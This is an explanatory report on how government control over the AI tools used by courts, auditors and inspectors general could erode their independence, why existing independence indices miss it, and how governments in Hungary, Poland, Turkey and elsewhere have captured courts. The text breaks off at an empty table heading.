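# Protecting the independence of courts, auditors and inspectors general that rely on government-supplied AI

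## What makes a court, an audit office or an inspector general independent?

Courts, national audit offices and inspectors general are public bodies that check the executive, meaning the government of the day with its ministries and agencies. Alongside their other work, each can find that a government broke the law or wasted public money. All three have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), and the executive buys, sets up, runs or pays for some of the systems they use. Whether this endangers their independence depends on what that independence consists of, which differs between the three, partly because they hold different positions within the state.

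Courts stand outside the executive. They settle disputes between private parties and also hear cases in which the state is the prosecutor, is a party to a civil suit, or has made a law or decision that someone wants overturned. A supreme audit institution, such as a court of audit or an auditor general, is a country's highest public auditor. It examines whether ministries spent money lawfully and, in performance audits, whether the spending was economical and achieved its purpose. It too sits outside the bodies it examines, and usually reports to parliament. It depends on others to act on its findings, except in some countries where those findings have the force of a judgment.

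An inspector general's office belongs to a government agency and audits and investigates that same agency. The United States has 70 inspectors general under statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), and most operate under a 1978 Act. Congress passed it to end the conflict of interest that arises when managers control the auditors of their own programmes. An inspector general under the Act therefore reports to both the agency head and Congress, hires the office's staff, and has direct access to the agency's records. The agency head cannot block an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds.

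### Law, practice and administration

Legal independence is what constitutions and statutes guarantee. Actual independence means that, in practice, the institution rules or reports against the government and the government complies. English judges long had more actual than legal independence. In the early 1980s the Lord Chancellor, a member of the government, could still remove a majority of them, but holders of the office had very rarely abused the power, according to a judgment that the Canadian Judicial Council's *Why Judicial Independence Matters* quotes. In some countries the constitution guarantees judges full independence, but they do not dare to rule against the governing party. Researchers who build indices of independence therefore try to score law and practice separately.

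Judges have disagreed about how much statutes matter to independence. Lord Sankey, himself a Lord Chancellor, came close to saying that they hardly matter, as the English case might suggest, when he told Parliament that "traditions cannot be repealed, but an Act of Parliament can be". Justice Gerald Le Dain of the Supreme Court of Canada valued tradition as a support, but he wrote that some conditions of independence are essential and that only specific legal rules can secure them. Tradition probably has even less to offer where the practice is new, since no old convention governs who may change the settings of a judge's research software.

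Le Dain wrote the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment of 19 December 1985 in *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen*, which remains the starting point for judicial independence in Canada. An Ontario judge had doubted his own independence because he thought the structure and administration of his court left too little separation from the executive. Beaudoin explains in *The Valente Case* (2015) that the ruling treats impartiality as a state of mind and independence as a status in relation to the executive, and that the test is whether people can reasonably see the court as independent. A litigant can therefore succeed by showing that the arrangement is bad enough, without showing that anyone swayed a judge.

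The Court named three conditions for judicial independence. The first is security of tenure, which means that a judge keeps the post during good behaviour and the government cannot dismiss a judge over an unwelcome ruling. The second is financial security, which stops the government from using salaries and pensions as reward or punishment. The third is the court's own control over the administrative matters that bear directly on judging. The Court found that the Ontario judge's court met all three conditions and dismissed the appeal.

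The third condition is the one relevant to software, and Le Dain defined it narrowly. It covers only administrative decisions that "bear directly and immediately on the exercise of the judicial function". Judges and commentators were already asking for much wider administrative independence, with courts controlling their own staff, budgets, case assignment and equipment. Le Dain thought some of this might be highly desirable, but that the constitution's guarantee of a fair trial did not require it. Two decades later, the Canadian Judicial Council's *Alternative Models of Court Administration* (2006) found that the courts had still not developed the condition further, and that the executive ran court administration in every province and territory.

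The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of chief justices, lists functions that bear directly and immediately on judging: assigning judges to cases, scheduling sittings, controlling case lists, allocating courtrooms and directing court staff in judicial operations. It adds that the list may have to grow as technology changes how courts run. Quebec's courts have sometimes protected much more minor matters, requiring the executive to provide courtroom ushers, leave judges' secretaries in their posts and keep judges' parking at the Montreal courthouse at a set price. Those rulings rested on a provision of Quebec's procedural code, though some of the cases also referred to *Valente*, and the Council's 2006 report considered the *Valente* definition broad enough to cover them. If the definition can cover parking, then by analogy it should arguably cover a program that drafts part of a judgment,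 though a government could answer that a judge is free to ignore the draft.

Administrative independence also does not guarantee that each judge decides freely. In Canadian doctrine, individual judges need protection from other judges too, including the chief justice. A court that took full control of its own AI system would keep the ministry out, but it would still have to make sure that its leadership did not use the system to pressure judges in their decisions.

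The auditors' counterpart to *Valente* is INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), which delegates of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions adopted by acclamation. *Valente* is a ruling on what the law requires, whereas the Declaration is a professional standard that binds no government and so can recommend more. It calls for constitutional guarantees of independence, including rules on removal that do not impair the independence of an audit office's members. Under the Declaration, an audit office should be able to request money directly from the body that decides the national budget and spend it as it sees fit. It should also have access to all records on financial management, choose its own programme of audits, and decide whether to work on the premises of the audited body or on its own.

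The Declaration also distinguishes external auditors from internal ones, a distinction that does not fit inspectors general neatly. It accepts that internal auditors are necessarily subordinate to the head of their department, with as much independence as the constitutional framework allows. An American inspector general is internal by that classification but, unlike an ordinary internal auditor, also reports to Congress.

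The 1977 Declaration mentions computers twice. It says that auditors should learn about electronic data processing, and that they should audit the government's spending on it, checking among other things for misuse and whether the information is useful. It treats the computer as something an auditor inspects, and makes no specific provision for an audited government supplying the auditor's own computer. The foreword to an edition published by INTOSAI (2009) comes closer to addressing this, since it says that audit offices need enough autonomy to secure material resources, among other things.

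### What the institutions use AI for

The best count of AI in courts comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body. In June 2026 its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* listed 176 tools, mostly European, including 51 added in 2025. CEPEJ classed 33 of those 51 as decision support, which includes summarising texts, extracting information from applications and calculating scales for sentencing or compensation. It also found that 25 give information and assistance, 14 sort, allocate or route cases, 11 remove names from documents, 9 search legal texts and 5 transcribe or translate. Many tools fall into two categories, so these figures add up to more than 51.

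The number needs careful interpretation because it counts tools rather than users, some countries report the modules of one system separately, and the earlier entries include much ordinary digitalisation. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. It also found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, although people report that it makes legal work faster.

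Individual judges use AI for much the same things. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, lists summarising evidence and submissions, researching the law, comparing cases, predicting outcomes, writing first drafts of opinions and proofreading. It cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44% of judges and other judicial staff had used AI for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. Use is presumably higher now.

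The executive supplies some of these tools directly. Spain's Ministry of the Presidency, Justice and Parliamentary Relations provides a suite that finds references to legislation in a document and anonymises the document automatically. CEPEJ classifies the bodies behind the tools it lists as public, private or academic. Public bodies are the largest group, but the totals do not separate tools that come from ministries from those that come from the courts themselves.

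CEPEJ's register covers only justice, and comparable figures for auditors and inspectors general are hard to find. They can use AI for search and summary as readily as judges can, and also for fraud scoring, in which software scores every payment or claim by how suspicious it looks and staff examine the highest. American inspectors general have been freer to use such methods since 2016, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress exempted them from restrictions on comparing records across agencies' databases by computer. Auditors can rarely check everything, so they examine a sample, and the Lima Declaration assumes that they decide how to draw it. When they use a scoring system, whoever designed the score shares in that decision.

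### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a ministry supplies judges with an AI research assistant, and a judge hearing a benefits appeal asks it for similar rulings and a short summary. Several separate factors determine what the assistant returns.

The model is the trained component that turns the request into an answer. In a tool of this kind it is usually a large language model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from a vast body of text and writes by producing likely continuations. Felsky and Eltis (2024) point out in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* that the choice of training data fundamentally influences what such a system produces. A court that receives a finished model has no part in that choice.

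Before the judge's request reaches the model, the system adds standing instructions. The operator writes these once, and they shape every answer, for example by telling the model to keep summaries to one page or to rely on official sources. Users do not normally see them. The system may then search a document store, a collection of laws, rulings or records, and pass the most relevant passages to the model. The search will not find a ruling that nobody put into the store, however close it is to the case.

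Thresholds matter most in systems that score or sort. If a fraud detector rates payments from 0 to 100, somebody has to decide whether an auditor sees every payment above 90 or every payment above 60, and the two settings may produce very different workloads and findings. Permissions determine who can use the system, read its contents or alter it. The system's configuration consists of the choice of model, the standing instructions, the document store, the thresholds and the permissions.

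Suppliers replace models and revise settings through updates, sometimes without any decision by the user. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges in the United Kingdom, in its notice *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was now on all judicial devices as part of a conventional update. The judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced the earlier guidance that October, no longer mentions Copilot Chat, and the law firm Hogan Lovells could find no stated reason for the change.

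The last part is the log, which records who used the system, what they asked, what it answered and who changed its settings. A court needs the log to discover that a setting has changed, but the log also shows whoever holds it what a judge was looking up before the ruling came out.

When the executive procures an AI system for one of these bodies, it chooses the supplier and the model and signs the contract that sets the terms for updates and access to the logs. When it configures the system, it writes the standing instructions, fills the document store and sets the thresholds, or hires someone to do so. Different organizations can handle procurement and configuration. For example, a ministry may buy a tool that a private company maintains and leave the document store to the court.

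Governments have always supplied courts with buildings, clerks and computers, and judges have accepted this. The Canadian Judicial Council accepts cooperation with the executive on technology and facilities as a practical necessity. Felsky and Eltis nonetheless see generative AI as different from earlier court technology because it affects adjudication itself, and they want judicial independence to take precedence in decisions about how it is bought and configured. Satterthwaite warns that a summary of evidence that omits or plays down some features may lead a judge to disregard them. How often that happens is an empirical question, and a judge who reads the whole file may notice the problem.

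The older safeguards were not designed for government-supplied AI. A ministry could leave every judge's tenure and salary alone and let the audit office spend its budget as it liked, yet still choose the model that both use and write its standing instructions. *Valente*'s third condition might cover this if a court held that these choices bear directly and immediately on judging. Otherwise, it is an open question whether protections designed for people also protect an institution whose tools belong to someone else.

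## How is independence measured, and what do the measures miss?

Independence is hard to observe. When a constitutional court upholds a government's law, the judges may have yielded to pressure or simply found the law valid. A ruling against the government is ambiguous too, since leaders sometimes welcome a court striking down a policy they never wanted. Researchers therefore infer independence from experts' ratings, surveys of judges and citizens, the text of statutes and, in one case, the share of a country's money that people keep in banks.

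Researchers also have to decide which kind of independence to measure. *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton, 2015) describes two kinds of actual independence. A judge has autonomy if her decisions reflect only her sincere evaluation of the legal record. She has power if, in addition, the government carries out her decisions. The paper aims to measure power, partly because a court that expects the government to ignore a ruling may soften it in advance, which makes autonomy difficult to measure on its own.

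### How V-Dem reconciles its experts

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its dataset covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2025, according to idw, a German science news service. Research assistants code facts that anyone can look up, and country experts rate the rest. Around five experts rate each country each year, and most rate only one country.

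V-Dem has two items on judicial independence, one for the high court and one for lower courts. In each, experts judge how often the courts merely follow the government's wishes, whatever their own view of the law, in cases that matter to the government. Two more items cover compliance, or how often the government obeys rulings it dislikes, again separately for the high court and other courts. In separate items on court packing and purges, experts assess whether the government added or removed judges that year for political reasons.

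V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive combines five items: the two on independence, the two on compliance, and one on whether the executive respects the constitution. V-Dem (2026) publishes a uniqueness score for each item, which is the proportion of its variation that the other items do not share. The scores range from 0.335 for compliance with the judiciary to 0.549 for respect for the constitution. The index leaves out purges and court packing, so dismissing judges lowers it only if experts also think that rulings, compliance or constitutional conduct have changed. The essay *When Do Courts Resist?* finds V-Dem's items valuable for detecting attacks on courts, but argues that researchers still lack a measure of whether courts can withstand them.

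Experts differ in how strictly they read a scale, and *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project corrects for this. The model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, high court independence in a given year, and that each expert perceives that level with some error. Experts then turn their perceptions into answers using personal cut-off points, so one expert's "usually" may be another's "about half the time". The model estimates each expert's cut-offs and typical error from the whole pattern of ratings, and gives little weight to experts whose answers hardly vary with the true level.

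This corrects for differences between experts, but if all five overlook the same development, their answers will agree and the score will be wrong despite its narrow margin of error.

### Linzer and Staton's hidden quantity

Linzer and Staton combine eight indicators published by other teams, much as V-Dem combines ratings from individual experts. Five of the indicators rate courts directly. The other three are proxies: a rating of constraints on the executive from the Polity project, a rating of law and order from the PRS Group, and the share of the money supply held in banks, on the theory that people deposit money where they trust the courts to protect property. The resulting index covers 200 countries from 1948 to 2012, although 58% of the values that the eight indicators could have supplied are missing.

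The model links each published rating to a hidden level of independence:

Pr(yᵣₖₜ = m) = F[βᵣ(τᵣₘ − xₖₜ)] − F[βᵣ(τᵣ₍ₘ₋₁₎ − xₖₜ)]

- xₖₜ is the hidden independence of the courts in country k in year t, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- yᵣₖₜ is the rating that indicator r gives that country in that year, and m is any one of the indicator's ordered categories.
- Pr is the probability of that rating.
- τᵣₘ is the threshold on the hidden scale between category m and the next one up. The threshold below the lowest category is minus infinity, and the one above the highest is plus infinity.
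- βᵣ is the indicator's discrimination, or how sharply its ratings respond to real differences. A value near zero means that the indicator is mostly noise.
- F is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.

The first F is the probability of a rating of m or lower and the second is the probability of a rating below m, so the difference is the probability of exactly m. A second equation ties each year to the one before:

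xₖₜ ~ N(xₖ₍ₜ₋₁₎, σₖ²), with x kept between 0 and 1

Here N is the normal distribution, centred on last year's value. Its variance, σₖ², reflects how much independence in country k tends to change from year to year. Linzer and Staton estimate σₖ² separately for each country, along with every x, β and τ.

In a simplified example, indicators A and B disagree about a country's courts. The country is in its first year in the data, so every value of x starts out equally likely. Each indicator has only two ratings, low and high, with the threshold at 0.5. A has the discrimination that Linzer and Staton estimated for the Polity rating, 12.2, and B has the one they estimated for the PRS rating, 3.8. A rates the courts low and B rates them high. The probability of A's rating is F[12.2(0.5 − x)], and the probability of B's is 1 − F[3.8(0.5 − x)]. Multiplying them shows how well each possible value of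 x explains both ratings.

| Hidden independence x | Probability that A gives "low" | Probability that B gives "high" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.242 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.772 | 0.406 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.228 | 0.594 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.758 | 0.02 |

Averaging all values of x between 0 and 1, weighted by the products, gives an estimate of about 0.35. If A's rating had been high and B's low, the estimate would be 0.65. A plain average of the two ratings would be 0.5 in both cases, because it weights them equally even though A is the better instrument.

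The second equation changes the result considerably. If the same country scored 0.8 last year and its score usually changes little (σ = 0.05), the same two ratings lower the estimate only to about 0.77.

The indicators disagree in this way about Cuba. The PRS rating, which reflects how orderly a society is as much as how independent its courts are, put Cuba near the top of its scale from the 1980s, while the other indicators put it near the bottom. A simple average jumps when the PRS data begin, but Linzer and Staton's estimate hardly moves. Their estimate rises slightly after 2005 because the Polity team judged that Raúl Castro had less control over the Politburo than Fidel. Control over the Politburo has little directly to do with judges, but the Polity rating has the most influence on the whole index. The indicator with the least influence, at 3.0, is an expert survey specifically about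 courts.

Pemstein and colleagues object that linking years in this way can smooth over sudden changes. When they tried it on V-Dem's data on political killings, Germany's good post-war ratings pulled up its scores for the years of the Holocaust, even though every expert had placed those years in the lowest category. Linzer and Staton had anticipated the problem. They let σₖ² differ between countries, and they suggest splitting a country's series in two at a known break such as a transition to democracy. Their index does show an abrupt rise in Spain after Franco's death. If a change is never publicly announced, however, researchers have no date at which to split the series.

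### Asking judges and the public

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), which brings together the bodies that govern courts in Europe, measures independence by surveying judges. In the first quarter of 2025, 19,136 judges from 30 countries answered its fifth survey, an anonymous online form that the national governing bodies sent to all their professional judges (ENCJ, 2025). Respondents rated the independence of their country's judges from 0 to 10. Average scores ranged from 5.9, in Ukraine, to 9.8, and ten judiciaries scored 9 or higher, counting England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland separately.

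The average had risen slowly since the first survey in 2015, but it stopped rising in 2025. Among judiciaries that took part in both of the last two rounds, it fell from 8.7 to 8.5, while judges' score for their own independence stayed at 9.1. In the same judiciaries, the share of judges who thought the government usually carries out judgments against its interests fell from 51% to 45%, and many others were not sure.

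Judges surveyed by the ENCJ rate themselves more highly than they rate their colleagues, and the ENCJ suspects some self-serving bias. Five large countries missed the 20% response target. Poland did not take part because its council is neither a member nor an observer of the ENCJ, so the survey has no score for one of the countries where judicial independence has been most in dispute. A companion survey of lawyers might have served as a check, but only 3,307 lawyers responded, and they were unevenly spread across countries (ENCJ, 2026).

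The European Commission's annual EU Justice Scoreboard compares the efficiency, quality and independence of member states' courts, without combining the figures into one ranking. For independence, it uses opinion polls of citizens and companies, along with descriptions of legal safeguards such as disciplinary procedures. In the 2025 poll of more than 25,000 people, 54% rated the independence of their country's courts and judges as very or fairly good (Agence Europe, 2025). Most citizens never see how a court is run, so such a poll probably reflects reputation and news coverage more than working conditions.

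The World Justice Project, a US non-profit, scores more than 140 countries from 0 to 1 in its Rule of Law Index, using household polls and questionnaires for lawyers and academics. The index measures whether the judiciary effectively limits the government, whether civil and criminal justice are free of improper government influence, and whether independent auditors and similar bodies limit the government. It is one of the few general indices that cover audit offices at all.

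### Measures for audit offices

Only one V-Dem item touches on auditors. Experts estimate how likely it is that a body outside the legislature, such as a comptroller general or an ombudsman, would investigate officials who broke the law and report against them. The item is nonetheless part of V-Dem's index of legislative constraints. Because it groups several kinds of body together, a strong prosecutor could raise the score of a country whose auditor is weak.

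The World Bank's 2021 index assessed the independence of supreme audit institutions in 118 countries against ten indicators, including the legal framework, the appointment of the head, financial and staffing autonomy, freedom to choose the scope of audits, and access to records. Only two countries reached the top band. The indicators mostly cover legal and formal arrangements, so an office with strong legal protections could score well even if its head were too timid to use them.

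The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices in developing countries, surveys the offices about their own independence every three years. It measures independence against INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007, which turned the general demands of the Lima Declaration into eight principles. One principle is that an audit office should have the money, staff and material resources it needs, and that the executive should not control its access to them. The stocktaking reports of 2020 and 2023 both described pressure on independence, particularly over budgets and access to information. The surveys may understate this pressure, because offices subject to it may be careful about what they write.

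No comparative index appears to cover inspectors general. Few countries have an office quite like the American one, and a rating designed for bodies outside the executive would fit inspectors general badly.

### Does any questionnaire cover the software?

The ENCJ survey comes closest to covering government-supplied AI, but several of its 33 questions touch on related issues without addressing it directly. One covers inappropriate pressure to decide a case in a particular way, which 6% of judges report. These judges can choose from eleven sources of pressure, including the government, the media and court management. But a judge can select "government" only if she recognises what happened as pressure, and one who receives an incomplete list of precedents from an AI tool may never notice that anything is missing.

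Judges are also asked whether anyone has allocated cases in breach of the established rules to influence the outcome. In Hungary 30% of judges believe this happens, and in Spain 22%. Where a program allocates cases, its settings are in effect the rules, so a ministry that adjusts them may be able to steer cases without breaking any rule that a judge could identify.

In the same survey, about 11% of respondents say they have had to follow guidelines that go against their professional opinion. The question covers only guidelines that judges developed, so it would not apply if a ministry's staff put the same guidance into an AI assistant's standing instructions.

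The ENCJ added a question about digitalisation to its survey of judges because of the pandemic. In 2025, 16% of judges said that changes in digitalisation had harmed their independence during the previous three years, and in ten judiciaries more than 20% did. The ENCJ thinks this may reflect the applications judges have to use, or ministries of justice leaving the judiciary out of digital projects. Judges could give the same answer because of a slow filing system or because a ministry has access to draft judgments. The question also covers only recent changes, so a judge whose ministry has always run the servers would have no change to report.

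In its contribution to the European Commission's 2026 report on the rule of law, ENCJ lists complaints from national councils that the executive controls the money for digitalisation and leaves judges out of the design. The councils also complain that safeguards against the executive reading judicial data are too weak, and that several countries have proposals to move court servers to new state institutions. The vice-president of Portugal's judicial council called government dominance of the courts' computer system "constitutionally illegitimate". The survey has no separate question on any of these complaints.

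The other measures are further away, as the items nearest to the subject show.

| Measure | Nearest item | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Whether courts merely follow the government's wishes in cases that matter to it | How the material reached the judges, and everything in routine cases |
| Linzer and Staton | Ratings of government influence on courts, among the eight indicators | Anything after 2012, and any form of control that the original teams did not rate |
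| World Justice Project | Improper government influence on civil and criminal justice | Influence that respondents cannot see |
| EU Justice Scoreboard | Courts' use of electronic case management, automatic case allocation and AI, under quality | Who operates these tools |
| World Bank index | Operational autonomy and access to records | Whose systems the auditors use to read the records |
| INTOSAI Development Initiative | Control over material resources | Whether these include software, data and settings |

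The most awkward of these problems is how the Scoreboard treats technology. A court system that adopts automatic case allocation looks more modern in the quality chapter regardless of who holds the administrator's password, and the independence chapter has no indicator for who controls the system.

### How a score could stay still

Suppose the ministry from the earlier example, which supplies judges with an AI research assistant, is in a country with excellent independence scores. In spring the ministry moves the courts' servers to a state technology agency. In summer the agency takes over the assistant's document store, and its staff begin deciding which benefits rulings it includes. By autumn the agency's administrators can read the logs. No judge has lost their post, the statutes on the judiciary have not changed, and the government still pays when it loses a case.

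V-Dem's experts would have little reason to change their answers. They consider cases that matter to the government, and a single benefits appeal seldom does. Even if it did, the judge would be ruling according to her sincere view of the law, though she had read only a selection of it. Linzer and Staton's definition of autonomy would arguably cover this, since it rules out undue external influence, but the indicators behind their index would not detect it. Given the same ratings as the year before, the model would put the country at much the same level, with no additional uncertainty. In the ENCJ survey, more judges might tick the digitalisation question, but their 0 to 10 ratings come from a separate question and could easily stay the same.

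These indices measure actual independence, which remains intact if nobody at the agency abuses the access and judges decide as they always did. But the country has still lost administrative independence, and the scores would be the same if the agency were quietly removing unwelcome rulings from the store. Researchers already record rules on tenure, because it is useful to know that a government can dismiss judges at will before it dismisses anyone. They should record who controls the software for the same reason.

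Most of the missing questions have factual answers:

1. Which body signs the contract for the software in which the institution researches, drafts, allocates cases or selects audits, and which body operates it?
2. Where are drafts, search histories and logs stored, and can any official or contractor of the executive read them without the institution's consent?
3. Who can change the model, the standing instructions, the document store, the thresholds or the permissions, and does the institution have to approve a change first?
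4. How many such changes were there in the past year, and how many did the institution learn about only afterwards?
5. Has anyone who does not answer to the executive compared the log of changes with the system's actual settings?
6. If the executive withdrew the system tomorrow, could the institution carry on with its work, and for how long?

An inspector general would answer the same questions about the host agency instead of the executive. Judges and auditors could also say whether they know who can see their searches, but a survey suits that question better because it is about perception.

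The first five questions are more like the factual questions V-Dem gives to research assistants than the judgements it asks of experts, and five outside academics are unlikely to know who administers a court's document store. Contracts and access lists would be better evidence. They would also help check the answers, because in some countries without a judicial council, the ministry of justice performs part or all of the council's role and would fill in the form.

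The ENCJ could start sooner than the global indices, since it already surveys judges and asks them about digitalisation. It could keep the existing wording, so that the 16% remains comparable. Judges who tick that item could then get two follow-up questions, one on whether the problem is how the software works or who controls it, and one on whether they have seen any evidence of outside access.

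## How have governments captured independent courts?

Capture is the process by which a government gains lasting control over an institution meant to check it. Governments have captured courts by changing who sits on them, who appoints and disciplines judges, or who manages the courts' daily business, usually by passing a law. They have seldom done it by telling judges how to rule. Six cases between 1990 and 2021 are documented well enough to date the steps.

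### Adding and emptying seats

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989 and faced a Supreme Court of five judges, all appointed by his predecessor. Menem planned to sell state companies and rule partly by emergency decree, and the court could have obstructed both. In April 1990 Congress passed a law raising the number of judges to nine. The law was valid in form, since the constitution left the size of the court to Congress. Justice Jorge Bacqué resigned in protest and a colleague also left, so Menem had six seats to fill instead of four. Argentines called the bloc that usually sided with him "the automatic majority". In December 1990 the enlarged court upheld a decree that had turned people's bank deposits into government bonds.

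In Venezuela the government of Hugo Chávez began with the lower courts. In 1999 an elected constitutional assembly declared a judicial emergency, and its commission dismissed hundreds of judges. Most of their replacements held provisional posts and were easy to remove. The new Supreme Tribunal of 20 judges still had some independence, and in August 2002 it ruled by 11 votes to 8 that four officers accused over that year's coup attempt should not stand trial. In May 2004 the governing majority passed a law that raised the tribunal to 32 seats and made it easier to suspend sitting judges. The law passed by simple majority, although the opposition argued that the constitution required two-thirds. By December the National Assembly had filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies, and the tribunal seldom ruled against the government afterwards.

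President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly in February 2021. At its first session, on 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and replaced them the same night. The constitution lets two-thirds of the Assembly remove judges, but only for causes specified by law, and the Assembly gave these judges no hearing. The outgoing chamber ruled that the dismissals were unconstitutional, but the Assembly ignored the ruling. At the end of August, a new law retired judges over 60 or with 30 years' service, roughly a third of the judiciary. Three days later, the new chamber allowed Bukele to stand for immediate re-election, which earlier rulings had prohibited.

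### The office that ran Hungary's courts

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. It started with the Constitutional Court, changing the nomination procedure that year so that it no longer needed opposition support for its candidates. Later in 2010, after the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament barred it from reviewing most budget and tax laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 Fidesz's majority had chosen most of them.

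Hungary's government used early retirement to remove judges from the ordinary courts. A law in force from January 2012 lowered their retirement age from 70 to 62 and forced out more than 200 of them, many of whom were court presidents or heads of chambers. The Constitutional Court annulled the rule in July 2012, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found it unlawful that November. Parliament then let the retired judges return or take compensation, but those who had led courts could recover their old positions only if nobody had filled them, so the government kept much of what it had gained.

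András Baka, president of Hungary's Supreme Court, had criticised in parliament the government's changes to the courts. The new constitution renamed his court the Kúria and ended his term three and a half years early. He was not eligible to lead the Kúria because a new rule required five years as a judge in Hungary, and his 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court ruled in his favour in 2016, partly because no Hungarian court had been able to review his dismissal.

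Fidesz could not replace all of Hungary's nearly 3,000 judges, so in January 2012 the government also moved the running of the courts from a council with a majority of judges to a new National Office for the Judiciary. Parliament elected Tünde Handó, the wife of a prominent Fidesz politician, to a nine-year term as the office's president. She managed the courts' budget, had the decisive say over most appointments, chose many court leaders, and could cancel a competition for a post when she disliked the outcome.

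Handó could also move a case from one court to another. The stated purpose was to relieve Budapest's overloaded courts, and the law allowed a transfer when a court could not hear a case within a reasonable time. But no binding criteria determined which cases she moved or where they went. In early 2012 she moved several prominent corruption prosecutions out of the capital, including that of Miklós Hagyó, a former Socialist deputy mayor, which went to the provincial town of Kecskemét.

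Transferring a case to Kecskemét can matter even if nobody tells the judge there how to rule or proves that she is biased, because an official with this power can pick a court after seeing which judges work there. The defendant will find it almost impossible to show that the official did so. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this kind of objection in 2016, in a civil case involving a company called Miracle Europe. It held that a court was not a "tribunal established by law" if the office's president had discretion to send the case there. Hungary had already dropped the power, which parliament wrote into the constitution in March 2013 and removed that autumn under European pressure. The Constitutional Court later found the earlier transfers unconstitutional.

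The office's other powers lasted longer. In 2019 the National Judicial Council, a body of judges with weak powers to supervise the office, asked parliament to remove Handó, and the governing majority refused. A 2023 reform, which Hungary passed to release frozen European Union money, gave the council a binding say over many administrative decisions. According to the European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Hungary* (2026), the council has used this power to reject the office's decisions to cancel competitions for two judges' posts, and three times in 2025 it had to request access to documents about planned legislation.

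Pay also became a way to put pressure on the courts. In November 2024 the justice ministry, the Kúria, the office and the council signed an agreement that linked pay rises to reforms of the courts. An ENCJ delegation visited Budapest in January 2025, originally to see how the council was using its new powers, and widened its enquiries because it was concerned about the agreement. Amnesty International Hungary (2026) reports that from January 2025 the pay of Kúria judges was tied to their president's, which put it far above everyone else's in the judiciary. Other judges have had rises of 15% and 10%, but their pay is not automatically linked to inflation or average earnings. The pay of the heads of several Hungarian authorities does have such a link, so it depends less on the government's goodwill each year.

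### Councils and discipline in Poland and Turkey

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) took over the Constitutional Tribunal in about 13 months, after a mistake by its opponents. In October 2015, shortly before losing an election to PiS, the outgoing majority chose five judges for the Tribunal, two of them for seats that would not fall vacant until December. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and in early December the new parliament chose five of its own. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly chosen, but the government ignored the ruling. In March 2016 it also refused to publish a ruling against its law on the Tribunal's procedure. When the Tribunal's president retired that December, a PiS choice succeeded him. The decisive steps, refusing to swear in judges and to publish the ruling, had no good basis in law.

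PiS then changed the rest of the judiciary, mostly by statute. In 2017 a law let the justice minister replace court presidents at will for six months, and he dismissed about 150 presidents and vice-presidents. In December of that year parliament gave its lower house the power to elect the 15 judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Judges had elected these members until then, and the law cut short the terms of those in office. Another law lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which affected 27 of its 72 judges, and created a Disciplinary Chamber whose judges the new council nominated.

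Resistance in Poland was stronger than in Hungary. Large crowds demonstrated, the Supreme Court's president kept coming to work after her supposed retirement, and Polish judges referred their own cases to the Court of Justice. In 2018 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate the retired judges, and the government did so within weeks. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended judges such as Igor Tuleya, who was off the bench for two years. The Court of Justice ruled against the Chamber in July 2021 and fined Poland €1 million a day that autumn, and Poland abolished the Chamber in 2022. By the time PiS lost power in late 2023, it controlled the Tribunal, the council and parts of the Supreme Court, but many ordinary judges were still ruling against it.

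New court presidents could also reassign judges within a court, and one of them moved Waldemar Żurek, the old council's spokesman, to another division without his consent. In 2021 the Court of Justice held in his case that such transfers can endanger judicial independence. Żurek is now the justice minister, and his ministry inherited another administrative tool from the same period, the software that assigns judges to cases.

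Turkey's government began with the council that decided appointments, transfers and dismissals for the whole judiciary. On 12 September 2010, 58% of voters approved a constitutional package that enlarged this body, the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, from 7 members to 22 and the Constitutional Court from 11 to 17. Judges and prosecutors would elect ten of the council's members from among their colleagues, and the European Commission called the package a step in the right direction. But candidates backed by the justice ministry won that autumn's election. When prosecutors opened corruption cases against ministers' families in December 2013, the government passed a law giving the justice minister more control of the council. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of that law.

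On 16 July 2016, the morning after an attempted coup, Turkey's judicial council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. Johannes Hahn, a European commissioner, said the list looked as if someone had prepared it in advance. Police detained two members of the Constitutional Court, and its other members later voted to dismiss them. Emergency decrees gave the purge a legal form, and around 4,000 judges and prosecutors lost their posts. In April 2017, almost seven years after the process began, the government won a second referendum with 51% of the vote, which removed the elected seats from the council. The president now appoints four of its 13 members and parliament seven, and the justice minister and a deputy hold the other two seats.

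### The levers side by side

| Lever | Where governments used it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
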